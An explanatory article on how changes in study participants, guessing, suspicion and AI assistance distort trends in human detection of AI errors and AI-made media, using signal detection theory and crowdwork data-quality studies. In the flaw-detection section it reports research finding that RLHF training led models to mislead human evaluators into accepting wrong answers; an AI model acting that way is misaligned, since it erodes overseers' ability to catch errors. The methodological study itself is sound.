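# How changes in who takes part distort comparisons of human detection rates over time

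## Detection rates over time and the people who produce them

People who work with an AI system have to notice when its output is wrong. For example, a programmer might review code written by a language model, or an editor might check a machine-made summary against the original. To measure how well people do this, researchers show them a mix of sound and flawed outputs and record the *detection rate*, which is the share of flawed outputs they flag. This rate matters to AI safety because developers train and supervise models partly on human judgements of their output, and a person who misses an error approves it.

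Models change every few months, so any one detection rate goes out of date quickly, and readers compare studies from different years to look for a trend. Suppose one team finds in 2022 that people catch 60% of the errors in a model's answers, and another finds 40% for a newer model in 2026. The people in two such studies often differ, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that human oversight is getting worse because newer models make more convincing errors. The second team probably recruited elsewhere, under different rules, when many participants had used chatbots for years and some may have had one open in another window. Any of these differences can change the detection rate even if the models stay the same.

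### Terms

A detection rate means little without the *false alarm rate*, the share of sound items that participants wrongly flag. Someone who flags every item has a detection rate of 100% but hasn't distinguished flawed items from sound ones.

Detection can refer to two different tasks. *Flaw detection* means finding errors in an AI's answer, code or plan. *Origin detection* means identifying which texts, images or conversation partners are AI rather than human. An AI-written essay can be free of errors, so someone who is good at one task may not be good at the other. Much of the research on how participants differ concerns origin detection, and its results apply to flaw detection only by analogy.

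The *participant pool* is everyone a study could have recruited, given its platform, date and entry rules. *Pool drift* is any change between studies in who takes part, what they know or what tools they use. One form is a *composition change*, in which different people take part, as when a laboratory moves from paid online workers to its own students. The other is a *within-person change*, in which the same people have learned, adapted or taken up new tools.

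The within-person form is easy to overlook because the description of the sample (age, sex, country, platform) can stay the same while it happens. Jones and Bergen (2024) found a likely case in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Participants chatted with a partner for five minutes and then said whether it was a human or a machine. They took real humans for machines a third of the time. Jones and Bergen attribute this to changing assumptions about AI: as people come to expect more of chatbots, they more readily suspect that a human is one. If so, the false alarm rate for human partners can rise from year to year even if the humans write the same way.

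### How a study finds its participants

Many participants come from crowdwork platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where researchers and companies post short online tasks and registered workers do them for pay. The researcher writes the task, sets the payment and decides who may see it. Common filters are country, first language and approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that task posters accepted. A researcher may, for example, admit only workers with approval rates above 95%. Some researchers add a qualification test, a few practice items with known answers that a worker must get right before the paid task opens. Pay also affects who signs up and how long they are willing to think about each item.

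Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024) recruited listeners through Prolific at $5 each for *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. Each listener tested their audio equipment and then judged 44 items, including four attention checks in which the recording stated the right answer. The researchers dropped anyone who failed any of these checks, which left the 604 people they report on. A team with laxer checks would have kept some of the people they dropped, and might well have measured a lower detection rate from the same platform in the same week.

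Flaw detection often takes more than a few seconds of listening, and researchers have recruited people for it outside crowdwork platforms. Some hire individual freelancers through Upwork, which is closer to ordinary hiring than to crowdwork. AI companies hire contractors directly and may keep them for many rounds of work, while university researchers can recruit students.

### Flaw detection from 2022 to 2024

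Three papers on flaw detection show how much the participants vary. In the earliest, OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), contractors wrote summaries that each hid a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other contractors from the same group then read a summary, consulted the source text as needed and listed everything wrong with the summary, with no time limit. They named the hidden flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time when they also saw eight criticisms written by a language model.

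In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model's errors harder to catch. In RLHF, developers train a model toward outputs that human raters, or an automatic stand-in for them, approve. Evaluators judged outputs of the same model from before and after this training, without knowing which was which. Freelancers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and students had ten minutes to judge a program. Wen and colleagues report the percentage of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, and the detection rates in the table are 100% minus that figure. They count an evaluator who gave exactly 50% confidence as having rejected the output, so some of the detections came from evaluators who were undecided.

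The third paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, is also from OpenAI. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained "critic" models to point out problems in code written by language models. The critics caught more bugs than human contractors paid for code review.

| Study | What participants checked | Who took part | Recruitment and pay | Human detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, 2022 | Summaries with a hidden flaw, written by people | Contractors fluent in English, most of them native speakers | Hired by OpenAI, paid hourly | 27% alone, 45% with model-written criticisms |
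| Wen and colleagues, 2024, answers | Answers from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B | 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students | Upwork; $3 per correct judgement, $1.50 per wrong one | 59% before RLHF, 35% after; with a second reward signal, 53% and 30% |
| Wen and colleagues, 2024, code | Programs from a fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 10 computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience | Universities; $1 to $9 per judgement, depending on correctness and confidence | Fell by 18 points after RLHF |
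| McAleese and colleagues, 2024 | Model-written code from assistant tasks | Contractors | Paid for code review | Below that of the critic models |

Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B were small models even in 2024, so the figures in these rows are not good estimates of how people fare against the models of 2026. They are still useful as a record of how researchers set up such studies.

Ordering the rows by date can produce almost any trend, depending on which rows are chosen. The rise from 27% in 2022 to 59% in 2024 suggests that people became about twice as good at catching flaws. But if the 2024 figure is the 30% that Wen and colleagues measured after training with their second reward signal, the rate barely changed. Neither comparison shows whether people improved, partly because the tasks differ so much. The contractors in 2022 had to name a particular flaw, which is almost impossible by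 guessing, whereas an evaluator in 2024 could have caught about half the wrong answers by flipping a coin. Time limits also differed, and the 2022 flaws came from people who were trying to hide them.

Even if a later team removed all of those differences by reusing the passages, the instructions and the time limit, the participants would still differ, because the team could not hire the labellers of 2022 as they were then. OpenAI's contractors had taken part in a project that collected tens of thousands of written criticisms, so many of them had probably had more practice at this exact task than most people ever get. The Upwork evaluators got some warm-up examples. They also earned twice as much for a right judgement as for a wrong one, while the contractors' hourly pay did not depend directly on finding the flaw. Even within the 2024 paper by Wen and colleagues, freelancers judged the answers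 and students judged the code, so the difference between the two rows combines the effects of the task's difficulty and the participants' skill.

Comparisons within one study are more reliable. The drop from 59% to 35% reflects a change in the model, because evaluators from the same pool judged both versions under the same conditions, and Wen and colleagues computed it only on questions that both versions got wrong. Their figures also show why the false alarm rate should be reported with the detection rate. In the same comparison, the share of answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 points and the share of mistaken judgements rose by almost 16, while the model's accuracy barely changed. These changes imply that, out of every hundred answers, evaluators accepted roughly 11 more wrong ones and rejected roughly 5 more right ones, so they had become worse at telling right answers from wrong,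 not just more trusting.

Saunders and colleagues also had one group of labellers critique summaries from models of different sizes. The labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the summaries from the weakest models and in more than 30% of those from the strongest. This difference comes from the models, but its cause is unclear, since the stronger models may have made fewer errors or errors that were harder to see.

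### A trend claim in the International AI Safety Report

Some claims about change over time rest on separate studies, including claims in documents that governments read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a survey of the evidence on AI risks by a large group of researchers, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that AI-generated content "has become harder to distinguish from real content" since the previous edition appeared in January 2025. They support this claim about origin detection with three references. The first is an experiment in which participants took text from OpenAI's GPT-4o for human writing 77% of the time. The second is a study in which listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. The third is a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers on deepfakes. They cite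 the meta-analysis and the voice study as evidence that people often do no better than chance.

The 77% comes from Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), who extended the earlier chat experiment by Jones and Bergen and kept its title. The first sample was 500 people from Prolific. Some played the human partners, and the rest questioned either a human, GPT-4, the older GPT-3.5, or ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The second sample was undergraduates, and the model was GPT-4o with the same prompt.

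| Sample | AI partner | AI judged human | Human judged human | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 46% | 33% |
| Undergraduates | GPT-4o | 77% | 71% | 23% | 29% |

The detection rate halved between the two samples, but the model and the participants changed at the same time, and the evidence on how much of the 23-point drop to attribute to each is mixed. Prolific workers judged GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 human 50% and 54% of the time, which is no measurable difference. A jump of 23 points for the next model looks large by comparison and gives some reason to suspect the change in participants. However, the false alarm rate moved by only 4 points, so a general readiness among students to answer "human" cannot explain most of the drop. Jones and Bergen had also found, in an exploratory analysis, that older participants were less accurate,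 so a switch to undergraduates should have helped detection, if it did anything. The model probably accounts for a good part of the change, but nobody can say how much. Separating the two effects would require students questioning the old GPT-4 or Prolific workers questioning GPT-4o.

The safety report's 80% comes from the first of two experiments that Barrington and colleagues ran on separate groups of listeners. In that experiment, 304 people heard pairs of recordings and said whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some of the voices were artificial. When a pair consisted of a real speaker and that speaker's clone, they answered "same person" about 80% of the time. This is a good measure of how well a clone impersonates someone, but it doesn't measure detection, because the listeners had no reason to suspect a fake. In the second experiment, another 300 people heard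 single recordings and said whether each was real or AI-generated. They caught 60.8% of the clones and wrongly flagged 32.6% of the real voices. Converting the 80% into a detection rate of 20% would understate the rate in the second experiment by a factor of three.

A claim about change since January 2025 also needs measurements from before and after that month. Barrington and colleagues released their results in October 2024, and the meta-analysis also dates from 2024, so both describe the period before the supposed change. That leaves only the chat experiment, which used two different samples.

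Barrington and colleagues list three earlier voice studies in which listeners were right 70.4%, 80% and 73% of the time. Their own listeners were right about 64% of the time, counting real and cloned voices together. Better cloning software may well have caused this apparent decline, since the earlier studies did not use the best commercial tools. But the studies also differed in their listeners, speakers and recordings, and one of them used only one English speaker and one Chinese speaker.

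The safety report's claim could still be true. Bengio and colleagues print four pictures of the same scene, made between 2022 and 2025, that clearly show image generators have improved. But the studies they cite don't measure how much harder detection has become for a fixed group of people.

A review of newer work has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, collected 30 origin-detection studies from 2025 and 2026 and concluded that, compared with earlier assessments, human accuracy "has not meaningfully improved over time". The participants include 600 Mechanical Turk workers, children aged six to ten, spine surgeons, security professionals and two expert poets. Accuracy ranges from 28% for 20 language instructors judging translations to 100% for the two poets. Ramos declined to compute a pooled average because the studies differed so much. The same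 objection applies to comparing them with earlier studies, but it is harder to see there because a comparison by date plots accuracy only against year.

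## How a change of participants distorts a trend

Two studies can each measure their own participants correctly, yet comparing them can still give a false picture of change. The simplest reason is that the mix of participants differed between the studies.

### The mix of participants

A detection rate is an average over everyone in the study. If the participants fall into groups, then

*observed rate = sum over groups of (the group's share of participants × the group's detection rate)*

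Suppose that in a first study, experienced chatbot users catch 80% of flawed answers and everyone else catches 50%. Experienced users make up 20% of the sample, so the study reports a detection rate of 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 56%. A few years later, another team tests a newer model whose errors are harder to see, and the two groups catch only 68% and 38%. Experienced users now make up 60% of the sample, so the reported rate is 0.6 × 68 + 0.4 × 38 = 56%. Both groups caught a smaller share of flawed answers, but the reported rate stayed the same. If experienced users had made up 80% of the second sample, the rate would have risen to 62%.

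Demographers have the same problem with death rates, because a country with many old people can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if people of every age are less likely to die there. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two rates into a part due to the make-up of the populations and a part due to the rates within each group. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, give the formula for both parts:

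*composition part = sum over groups of (average of the group's two rates × change in its share)*

*rate part = sum over groups of (average of the group's two shares × change in its rate)*

In the example, the average rates are 74% for experienced users and 44% for the others. The experienced users' share rose by 40 points and the others' share fell by 40, so the composition part is 0.74 × 40 − 0.44 × 40 = +12 points. Both groups' rates fell by 12 points, so the rate part is −12 points, and the two parts cancel.

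With only two groups, the composition part is the change in share multiplied by the average gap between the groups. Here that is 40% of 30 points, or 12 points. This calculation is a quick way to check whether a change in the mix could explain a trend. If the groups had differed by only 10 points, the same shift would have moved the overall rate by 4 points, too little to hide a fall of 12.

When the groups change by different amounts, the split depends on how we weight them. Suppose experienced users fall by 20 points, to 60%, and the others by only 5, to 45%. The overall rate then goes from 56% to 54%. The fall within groups is 8 points if we weight the groups as in the first study, 14 if we weight them as in the second, and 11 by Kitagawa's averages. All three figures are valid, since each describes a different population. Kitagawa also devised a version with a third part, for the interaction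 between the two changes. With the first study as the baseline, it gives +12 points for composition, −8 for rates and −6 for the interaction.

Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only each group's share and rate, so a reader can apply it to old papers without the individual answers. But both papers being compared must report results for the groups that matter. A team working in early 2022 had little reason to ask participants how often they used chatbots, because ChatGPT came out only that November. If the team didn't ask, nobody can now split its results by chatbot use.

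Even with good records, the rate part combines the effect of the model with everything else that changed within the groups, such as what people learned between the studies. The meaning of a group's label can also change. Someone who had used a chatbot ten times would have counted as experienced in early 2023 but would hardly count as experienced now.

### Suspicion and skill

A detection rate can also rise because people become more suspicious. Suppose participants in one study flag 70% of the flawed answers and 20% of the sound ones, and participants in a later study flag 80% and 31%. The detection rate has risen by 10 points, but that alone doesn't show that people got better at telling flawed answers from sound ones, because they also flagged more of the sound ones. Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate this ability from how readily people say "flawed".

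In this theory, each answer gives the reader an impression of wrongness, weak or strong. Flawed answers give stronger impressions on average, but some sound answers look odd and some flawed ones look fine. The reader flags every answer whose impression exceeds their threshold. In the simplest version, the impressions from sound answers and from flawed answers form two bell curves of the same width, with the curve for flawed answers further up the scale.

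*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Someone with a d′ of 0 can't tell flawed answers from sound ones at all. The *criterion*, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the reader is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means that the reader flags readily. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the theory to people who check AI-assisted work, with the usual formulas:

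*d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]*

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1.

| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study | 70% (z = 0.52) | 20% (z = −0.84) | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Later study | 80% (z = 0.84) | 31% (z = −0.50) | 1.34 | −0.17 |

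Sensitivity has hardly changed, but the criterion has shifted: participants in the earlier study were slightly reluctant to flag items, while those in the later study were slightly eager to. The later participants caught more flaws because they flagged more items overall, whether or not the items were flawed.

Reporting overall accuracy instead doesn't solve the problem. If half the answers are flawed, accuracy is 75% in the earlier study and 74.5% in the later one, which hides the change in suspicion. If four fifths are flawed, accuracy rises from 72% to 78%, although nobody became more skilled. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this criticism of research on AI-assisted decisions, where evaluations often report accuracy and agreement with the AI and so miss a shift in the threshold. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also treats monitoring AI systems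 as a signal detection task.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, using language models instead of people. Five models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, each of which came with a more or less detailed account of how it had supposedly been checked. The models rejected 99% to 100% of the bad recommendations however detailed the account was. But as the accounts became more detailed, the share of good recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The arithmetic is the same for people. When a detection rate is already near 100%, it has almost no room to rise, so growing suspicion can show only in the false alarm rate.

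#### A year of growing suspicion

Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, found what looks like the same shift in origin detection by people. Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI post pictures, videos and audio clips and argue about whether they are AI-made. Some submitters already know the answer and reveal it later. Elmas compared the community's verdict with the revealed answer for 285 such items, posted over about a year. The community mistook 55 of the 166 real items for AI and missed 24 of the 119 AI-made ones.

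Elmas reports the trend in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is a probability. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 80% has log-odds of about 1.39. The scale is useful for comparing shifts in rates because a percentage has less room to move near 0% or 100%. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises 50% to 73% but 90% only to 96%. The choice of scale can change which of two groups declined more. In the first example above, both groups lost 12 points, but experienced users lost 0.63 in log-odds and the others 0.49.

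On r/RealOrAI, the log-odds of a false alarm on a real item rose by 0.15 a month. At that pace, a false alarm rate of 20% would reach about 53% after ten months. The log-odds of catching an AI-made item rose by 0.13 a month, though the evidence for this trend is weaker (p = 0.056). The two trends roughly offset each other, and overall accuracy did not change measurably. Someone who looked only at the AI-made items would have concluded that people were getting better at spotting them.

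Elmas attributes the change to a general rise in suspicion as AI content becomes common. That is plausible, but the forum also grew very fast in this period, and newcomers may have been more suspicious than the early members. Submitters also chose the pictures, so if they began to pick real ones that looked more artificial, false alarms would have risen without any change in the people judging them.

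#### Limits of d′

The chat experiment first used Prolific workers and GPT-4, then undergraduates and GPT-4o. Between the two samples, d′ calculated from the published rates fell from about 0.34 to about −0.19. The second value is negative because the students judged the AI to be human more often than they judged real humans to be human. A change in threshold alone would not have lowered d′.

However, d′ can change with the participants even if nobody's skill does. For example, suppose two people each have a d′ of 2. One flags only what seems clearly wrong, catching 50% of the flaws with 2% false alarms. The other flags anything slightly doubtful, catching 98% with 50% false alarms. A researcher who pools their answers gets a hit rate of 74%, a false alarm rate of 26%, and a d′ of only 1.28. If people now disagree more about how far to trust AI than they did in 2022, a pooled analysis will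 show a decline in sensitivity even if no individual's sensitivity has declined.

Researchers can avoid this by calculating d′ for each person and then averaging, but each person needs to judge enough items. Otherwise, many people catch all the flaws or none, which makes z infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues also use, adds half a hit to the count and one item to the total. Someone who catches 4 flaws out of 4 then gets a rate of 90% (z = 1.28), and someone who catches 20 out of 20 gets 98% (z = 1.98). Because a perfect score produces a much higher z in the longer study, even d′ is hard to compare between studies of different lengths.

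The assumption that both curves have the same width may also be wrong. Errors range from glaring to almost invisible, so impressions of flawed answers probably vary more than impressions of sound ones. In that case, the calculated d′ falls slightly as people become more suspicious. The drop from 1.37 to 1.34 in the example is small enough for this effect alone to explain it.

### Guessing and outside help

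Some participants in online studies click through without reading. If a share q of the participants do this and flag a share g of the items, while attentive participants flag a share r, then

*observed rate = (1 − q) × r + q × g*

Suppose attentive people catch 70% of the flaws with 20% false alarms, and a fifth of the sample flips a coin on every item. The detection rate becomes 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66%, and the false alarm rate becomes 26%. Both move toward 50%, and d′ drops from 1.37 to 1.06. If attentive people catch fewer than half the flaws, the same guessers raise the detection rate, for example from 30% to 34%.

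*Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* describes the same pull toward the middle in survey data. Problematic respondents were two to three times as likely as others to report using cleaning products on their skin, and eight to twenty-nine times as likely to report gargling or drinking bleach solution. They were also less likely to report ordinary extra cleaning, which most other respondents reported. In relative terms, careless answers distort the reported rates of the rarest behaviours most. Similarly, in a study where people almost never raise false alarms, a few guessers can multiply the false alarm rate.

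Some inattentive people give the same answer every time instead of guessing at random. If a fifth of participants approved everything (g = 0), the detection rate in the example would fall to 56% and the false alarm rate to 16%. People who agree with whatever the question suggests may flag everything, which raises both rates. When participants have to name the flaw, as they did for Saunders and colleagues, careless people almost never succeed, so a larger share of them lowers the detection rate.

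Participants who consult a language model usually push the rate the other way. If a share h of the participants do so, and participants with this help have a detection rate of a, then

*observed rate = (1 − h) × r + h × a*

Peh and colleagues analyse tests where AI is allowed and assume that a candidate who can't do the task falls back on the AI's answer. In flaw detection, people who consult a model would then keep the share r of flaws they found themselves and catch a share m of the rest through the model, so their detection rate is a = r + (1 − r) × m. Suppose people alone catch 40% of flaws, three in ten consult a model, and the model catches 60% of what they missed. Those who consult it then catch 76%, and the study's overall detection rate is about 51%. This fallback can only add false alarms, since the model will sometimes object to a sound answer.

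The fallback assumption is generous. Models may tend to miss the same flaws that people miss, which would make m smaller than the model's overall detection rate. Some participants may also replace their own judgement with the model's. In that case, a equals the model's detection rate, and consulting the model makes the result worse if that rate is below 40%.

Help from a current model is likely to matter most for older outputs. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. Errors by weaker models were easier to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to build coherent arguments on an early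 mistake.

We can use these two figures as values of m in the formula. Suppose people alone would catch 40% of the flaws in both an older model's outputs and a newer model's, and three in ten consult Qwen2.5-72B when they find nothing. The measured detection rate would be 52% for the older outputs and 43% for the newer ones, a gap of 9 points even though unaided people find the two equally hard. If researchers measured 40% on the older outputs in 2022 and a repeat today gave 52%, the same help would also make people seem to have improved since then.

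The 68% and 17% figures come from mathematics problems and from models that are now old. The gap may well differ for summaries or code and for the models of 2026, but the mechanism requires only that the assistant catches more of an older model's errors than of a newer one's. Updates to an assistant can also change the results of otherwise identical studies, so Peh and colleagues treat any change of model as a new version of the test and re-estimate how often the AI passes each item by itself.

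Outside help also makes a study's measurements of people less precise. Peh and colleagues calculate that if the AI alone would pass an item half the time, the item provides a third as much statistical information about a person who finds it moderately difficult. Researchers would need three times as many items for the same precision.

### Why analysis alone cannot separate the causes

When each model generation has a new sample of participants, a statistician can't remove these distortions from the published results.

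Educational testers face the same problem when they change an exam from year to year. Kolen (1988), in *Traditional Equating Methodology*, gives the example of an average score on a 40-question test that rises from 27 to 30 when both the questions and the students are new. No one can tell from the averages alone whether the questions became easier, the students better, or both. *Test Equating of the Medical Licensing Examination in 2003 and 2004* reports a real case where it was both. The researchers could establish this because the two exams shared some questions.

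In a detection study, the model's outputs take the place of the exam questions. We can write the log-odds of detection as the sum of three effects: one for the model, one for the participants, and one for the date, which covers anything that affects everyone tested at that time, such as recent news about AI errors. Suppose the detection rate falls from 60% to 40%, a change of −0.81 in log-odds. The newer model's errors could be harder to see and account for the whole change. They could also have lowered the log-odds by 1.2, while better participants raised them by 0.39. Or the model might have made no difference, and worse participants lowered the log-odds by 0.81. All three explanations fit the two results equally well, so no statistical test can show which is right. A larger sample would only measure the 60% and the 40% more precisely. A longer series doesn't help, because each further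 study adds one result and three new unknowns.

Population researchers face a milder version of this problem when they try to separate the effects of age, calendar year and year of birth, because any two of these determine the third. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* shows that an analyst can add any amount to the slopes for age and birth year, subtract it from the slope for calendar year, and fit the data equally well. Researchers can still separate bends and jumps in the trends, because each calendar year includes people of many ages. A series of detection studies with one new sample per model generation has only one combination of model and participants at each date, so even a sudden jump could have any of the three causes.

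An analyst can reach an answer by assuming, for instance, that the participants did not change, but the answer then depends on that assumption. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* describes a case from autism research in which a critic pointed out that the method used could as easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

More data can help only if it is the right kind. The grid below has a row for the participants available at each date and a column for each generation of outputs. Each cell lists the study designs that can provide data for that combination.

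| Participants as they were in | Outputs from 2022 models | Outputs from 2024 models | Outputs from 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | New sample each time; fixed panel | Impossible | Impossible |
| 2024 | Anchor stimuli | New sample each time; fixed panel | Impossible |
| 2026 | Anchor stimuli; all generations in one study | Anchor stimuli; all generations in one study | New sample each time; fixed panel; all generations in one study |

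Most published comparisons use only the diagonal, with new people and new outputs at each date. A team that tests all generations in one study fills the bottom row instead. Either the same people judge outputs from every generation, or the team divides them at random between generations. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, sets out the conditions for the equivalent exam designs. Using the same people throughout requires fewer participants but fails if they tire or learn as they go, a problem that random division avoids. Both designs can show how much harder the newer outputs are for people today, but not whether people today differ from those of 2022.

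For that, a team has to fill cells below the diagonal by showing new participants *anchor stimuli*, items that earlier participants also judged. The team can then correct for changes in the participants, although Kolen warns that no statistical procedure adjusts completely when the groups differ. A *fixed panel*, in which the same people return for each round, stays on the diagonal but rules out composition changes as long as nobody leaves, though people can still learn between rounds. *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* makes the same distinction for exams, where testing the same people twice controls for stable differences in ability but not for changes in ability between sittings.

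Researchers can only estimate how earlier participants would have done on later outputs. The outputs of 2026 models did not exist in 2022, and people who know as little about chatbots as most did then are now hard to find. Suppose participants in 2022 caught 60% of the flaws in 2022 outputs, and participants in 2026 catch 75% of the same flaws but only 20% of those in 2026 outputs. If the later participants' advantage of 15 percentage points carries over to the new outputs, the earlier participants would have caught 5% of the new flaws. If the advantage carries over in log-odds instead, they would have caught 11%. If the advantage came entirely from consulting a model that is good at finding old errors and poor at finding new ones, they would have caught nearly 20%.

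### Directions of bias

The table shows which way each kind of drift moves the later study's results, compared with what participants like those in the earlier study would have produced. Drift that raises the later detection rate can hide a real decline, and drift that lowers it can exaggerate a decline or make one appear where there was none. Several kinds of drift usually occur at once, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

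| Drift in the later study | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| More people from a group that catches more flaws | Up | Sign unknown, since the group may be more skilled or just more suspicious |
| More people from a group that catches fewer flaws | Down | Sign unknown |
| More experience with chatbots | Sign unknown, since people may learn typical errors but also come to trust the output | Sign unknown |
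| More suspicion of AI | Up | Up |
| More trust in AI | Down | Down |
| More disagreement about how readily to flag | Sign unknown; pooled d′ goes down | Sign unknown |
| More coin-flipping on yes-or-no questions | Toward 50% | Toward 50% |
| More people who approve everything | Down | Down |
| More careless people when the task is to name the flaw | Down | Sign unknown |
| More people who use a model as a fallback | Up, probably most for older outputs | Up |
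| More people who adopt a model's verdict instead of their own | Sign unknown; up only if the model catches more than they would | Sign unknown |

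## How the crowdwork platforms changed

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005, and by 2016 nearly half the studies in top psychology journals used it, according to *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022). Many of those studies admitted US workers with an approval rate of at least 95%. Studies that applied this rule years apart did not necessarily draw on the same kind of people, as several teams found when they put the same questions to the platform's workers at different times. These teams used surveys and standard psychology tasks, not flaw detection or origin detection, so their results show how the pool changed but not how much any detection rate changed as a result.

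### The same survey in 2013, 2018, 2019 and 2022

*Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?* (Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues, 2023) reports the longest comparison. The researchers posted a survey about social media four times, always for US workers with a 95% approval rate. It had 25 statements to rate on a seven-point scale, several open-ended questions, and two reading-comprehension questions as attention checks. The last three versions were identical, and the first, from 2013, differed only slightly.

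The team cleaned the data with a points system that counted wrong answers to the comprehension questions, blanks, nonsense in the written answers and finishing in under six and a half minutes. It allowed two errors. The rule was meant to be lenient, so a worker who rushed, or who wrote almost nothing but passed both checks, stayed in the data. In 2022 two judges scored every response separately, agreed on 241 of the 250 and settled the other nine by discussion.

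| Date | Responses | Discarded | Gap between highest and lowest average rating, after cleaning | Detection rate if discarded workers guessed | False alarm rate if discarded workers guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 250 | 6 (2.4%) | 4.23 | 70% | 21% |
| April 2018 | 500 | 26 (5.2%) | 3.74 | 69% | 22% |
| February 2019 | 500 | 62 (12.4%) | 3.51 | 68% | 24% |
| June 2022 | 250 | 222 (88.8%) | 3.04 | 52% | 47% |

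The last two columns show hypothetical results for a flaw-detection study with the same workers and no data cleaning, assuming careful workers caught 70% of flaws with 20% false alarms and everyone else flipped a coin. The detection rate would have dropped by 18 points between 2013 and 2022 with no change in the model or in the careful workers. Real low-quality workers don't all guess at random, so the true distortion could have been smaller or of a different kind.

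#### Limited English

Marshall and colleagues attribute most of the discarded responses to limited English, not to cheating. One question asked workers to describe the last time they removed something from a social network, and almost 10% of the 2022 responses gave a literal time, such as "11:00 PM". Another asked which company Greg and Homer, two characters in the survey, worked for. At least 17 people answered with names and phrases from *The Simpsons*, apparently after typing the question into a search engine. Others pasted in statistics about internet use when asked what they did online. A native speaker who wanted to save time would have typed a few words, so the effort of searching and pasting suggests that these people were trying to do the task but didn't understand it.

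Some accounts also gave the same strange answers. Five wrote that a character was looking for a job as "women". Either one person controlled several accounts or several people were helping each other, so the 250 responses may have come from fewer than 250 people.

The ratings changed too. Before cleaning, the 2022 averages for all 25 statements lay between 4.54 and 5.18, so workers on average mildly agreed with every statement, including those that earlier workers had rejected. Kay (2025) describes a similar pattern among 562 Mechanical Turk workers. The more strongly they agreed that they slept soundly, the more strongly they tended to agree that they did not sleep well (a correlation of 0.54, where a negative one would be expected). In a detection study, workers who tend to agree regardless of content would lower the detection rate if asked "Is this answer correct?" and raise it if asked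 "Does this answer contain an error?"

#### What the attention checks let through

Of the 222 responses discarded in 2022, 69 passed both attention checks, as did 26 of the 28 that Marshall and colleagues kept. A team that relied on the two checks alone would have kept 95 responses, of which the full rule discarded 73%. Under the table's assumptions, that team would have measured a detection rate of 55% and a false alarm rate of 42%, and could have truthfully reported that every participant it kept had passed both checks.

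Even the full rule probably left some poor responses in the data. On eight statements that Marshall and colleagues examined more closely, average ratings shifted only slightly from 2013 to 2019, but the cleaned 2022 averages departed from the earlier pattern. With 28 people left, chance could explain much of that change. The gap between the highest and lowest averages also narrowed, which chance explains less well because random variation in a small sample usually widens that gap. At least three of the 28 people showed signs of limited English.

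#### How far to trust the 88.8%

This figure comes from a single batch of 250, which workers completed in about two hours on a Monday afternoon. Nobody ran the survey between February 2019 and June 2022, so we don't know whether quality fell suddenly or gradually. The judges may also have become better at recognising answers in poor English, which Marshall and colleagues say was hard in 2018, when such answers were still rare. The earlier discard rates may therefore be somewhat too low by comparison, but that could hardly explain a rise from 12% to 89%.

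A discard rate also applies only to one study, with its particular task, pay and filters. Webb and Tangney (2022) judged that only 14 of their 529 Mechanical Turk responses, or 2.6%, were valid. In a reply, *The burden for high-quality online data collection lies with researchers*, Cuskley and Sulik (2024) object that readers took the 2.6% as a figure for the whole platform, which Webb and Tangney had not claimed. The 88.8% could be misread in the same way. Marshall and colleagues used the ordinary approval filter and did not try a list of pre-screened workers, and such lists made a large difference.

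### Trouble from 2018 to 2020

Researchers began to worry about MTurk in the summer of 2018, when many noticed nonsense answers and suspected bots. Chmielewski and Kucker (2020), in *An MTurk Crisis?*, compared four waves of data from before, during and after it. During that summer, and to some extent afterwards, more participants failed checks on the validity of their responses, a widely used personality questionnaire became less reliable, and well-established findings failed to replicate. Screening the data reduced these problems, which suggests that many careful workers remained.

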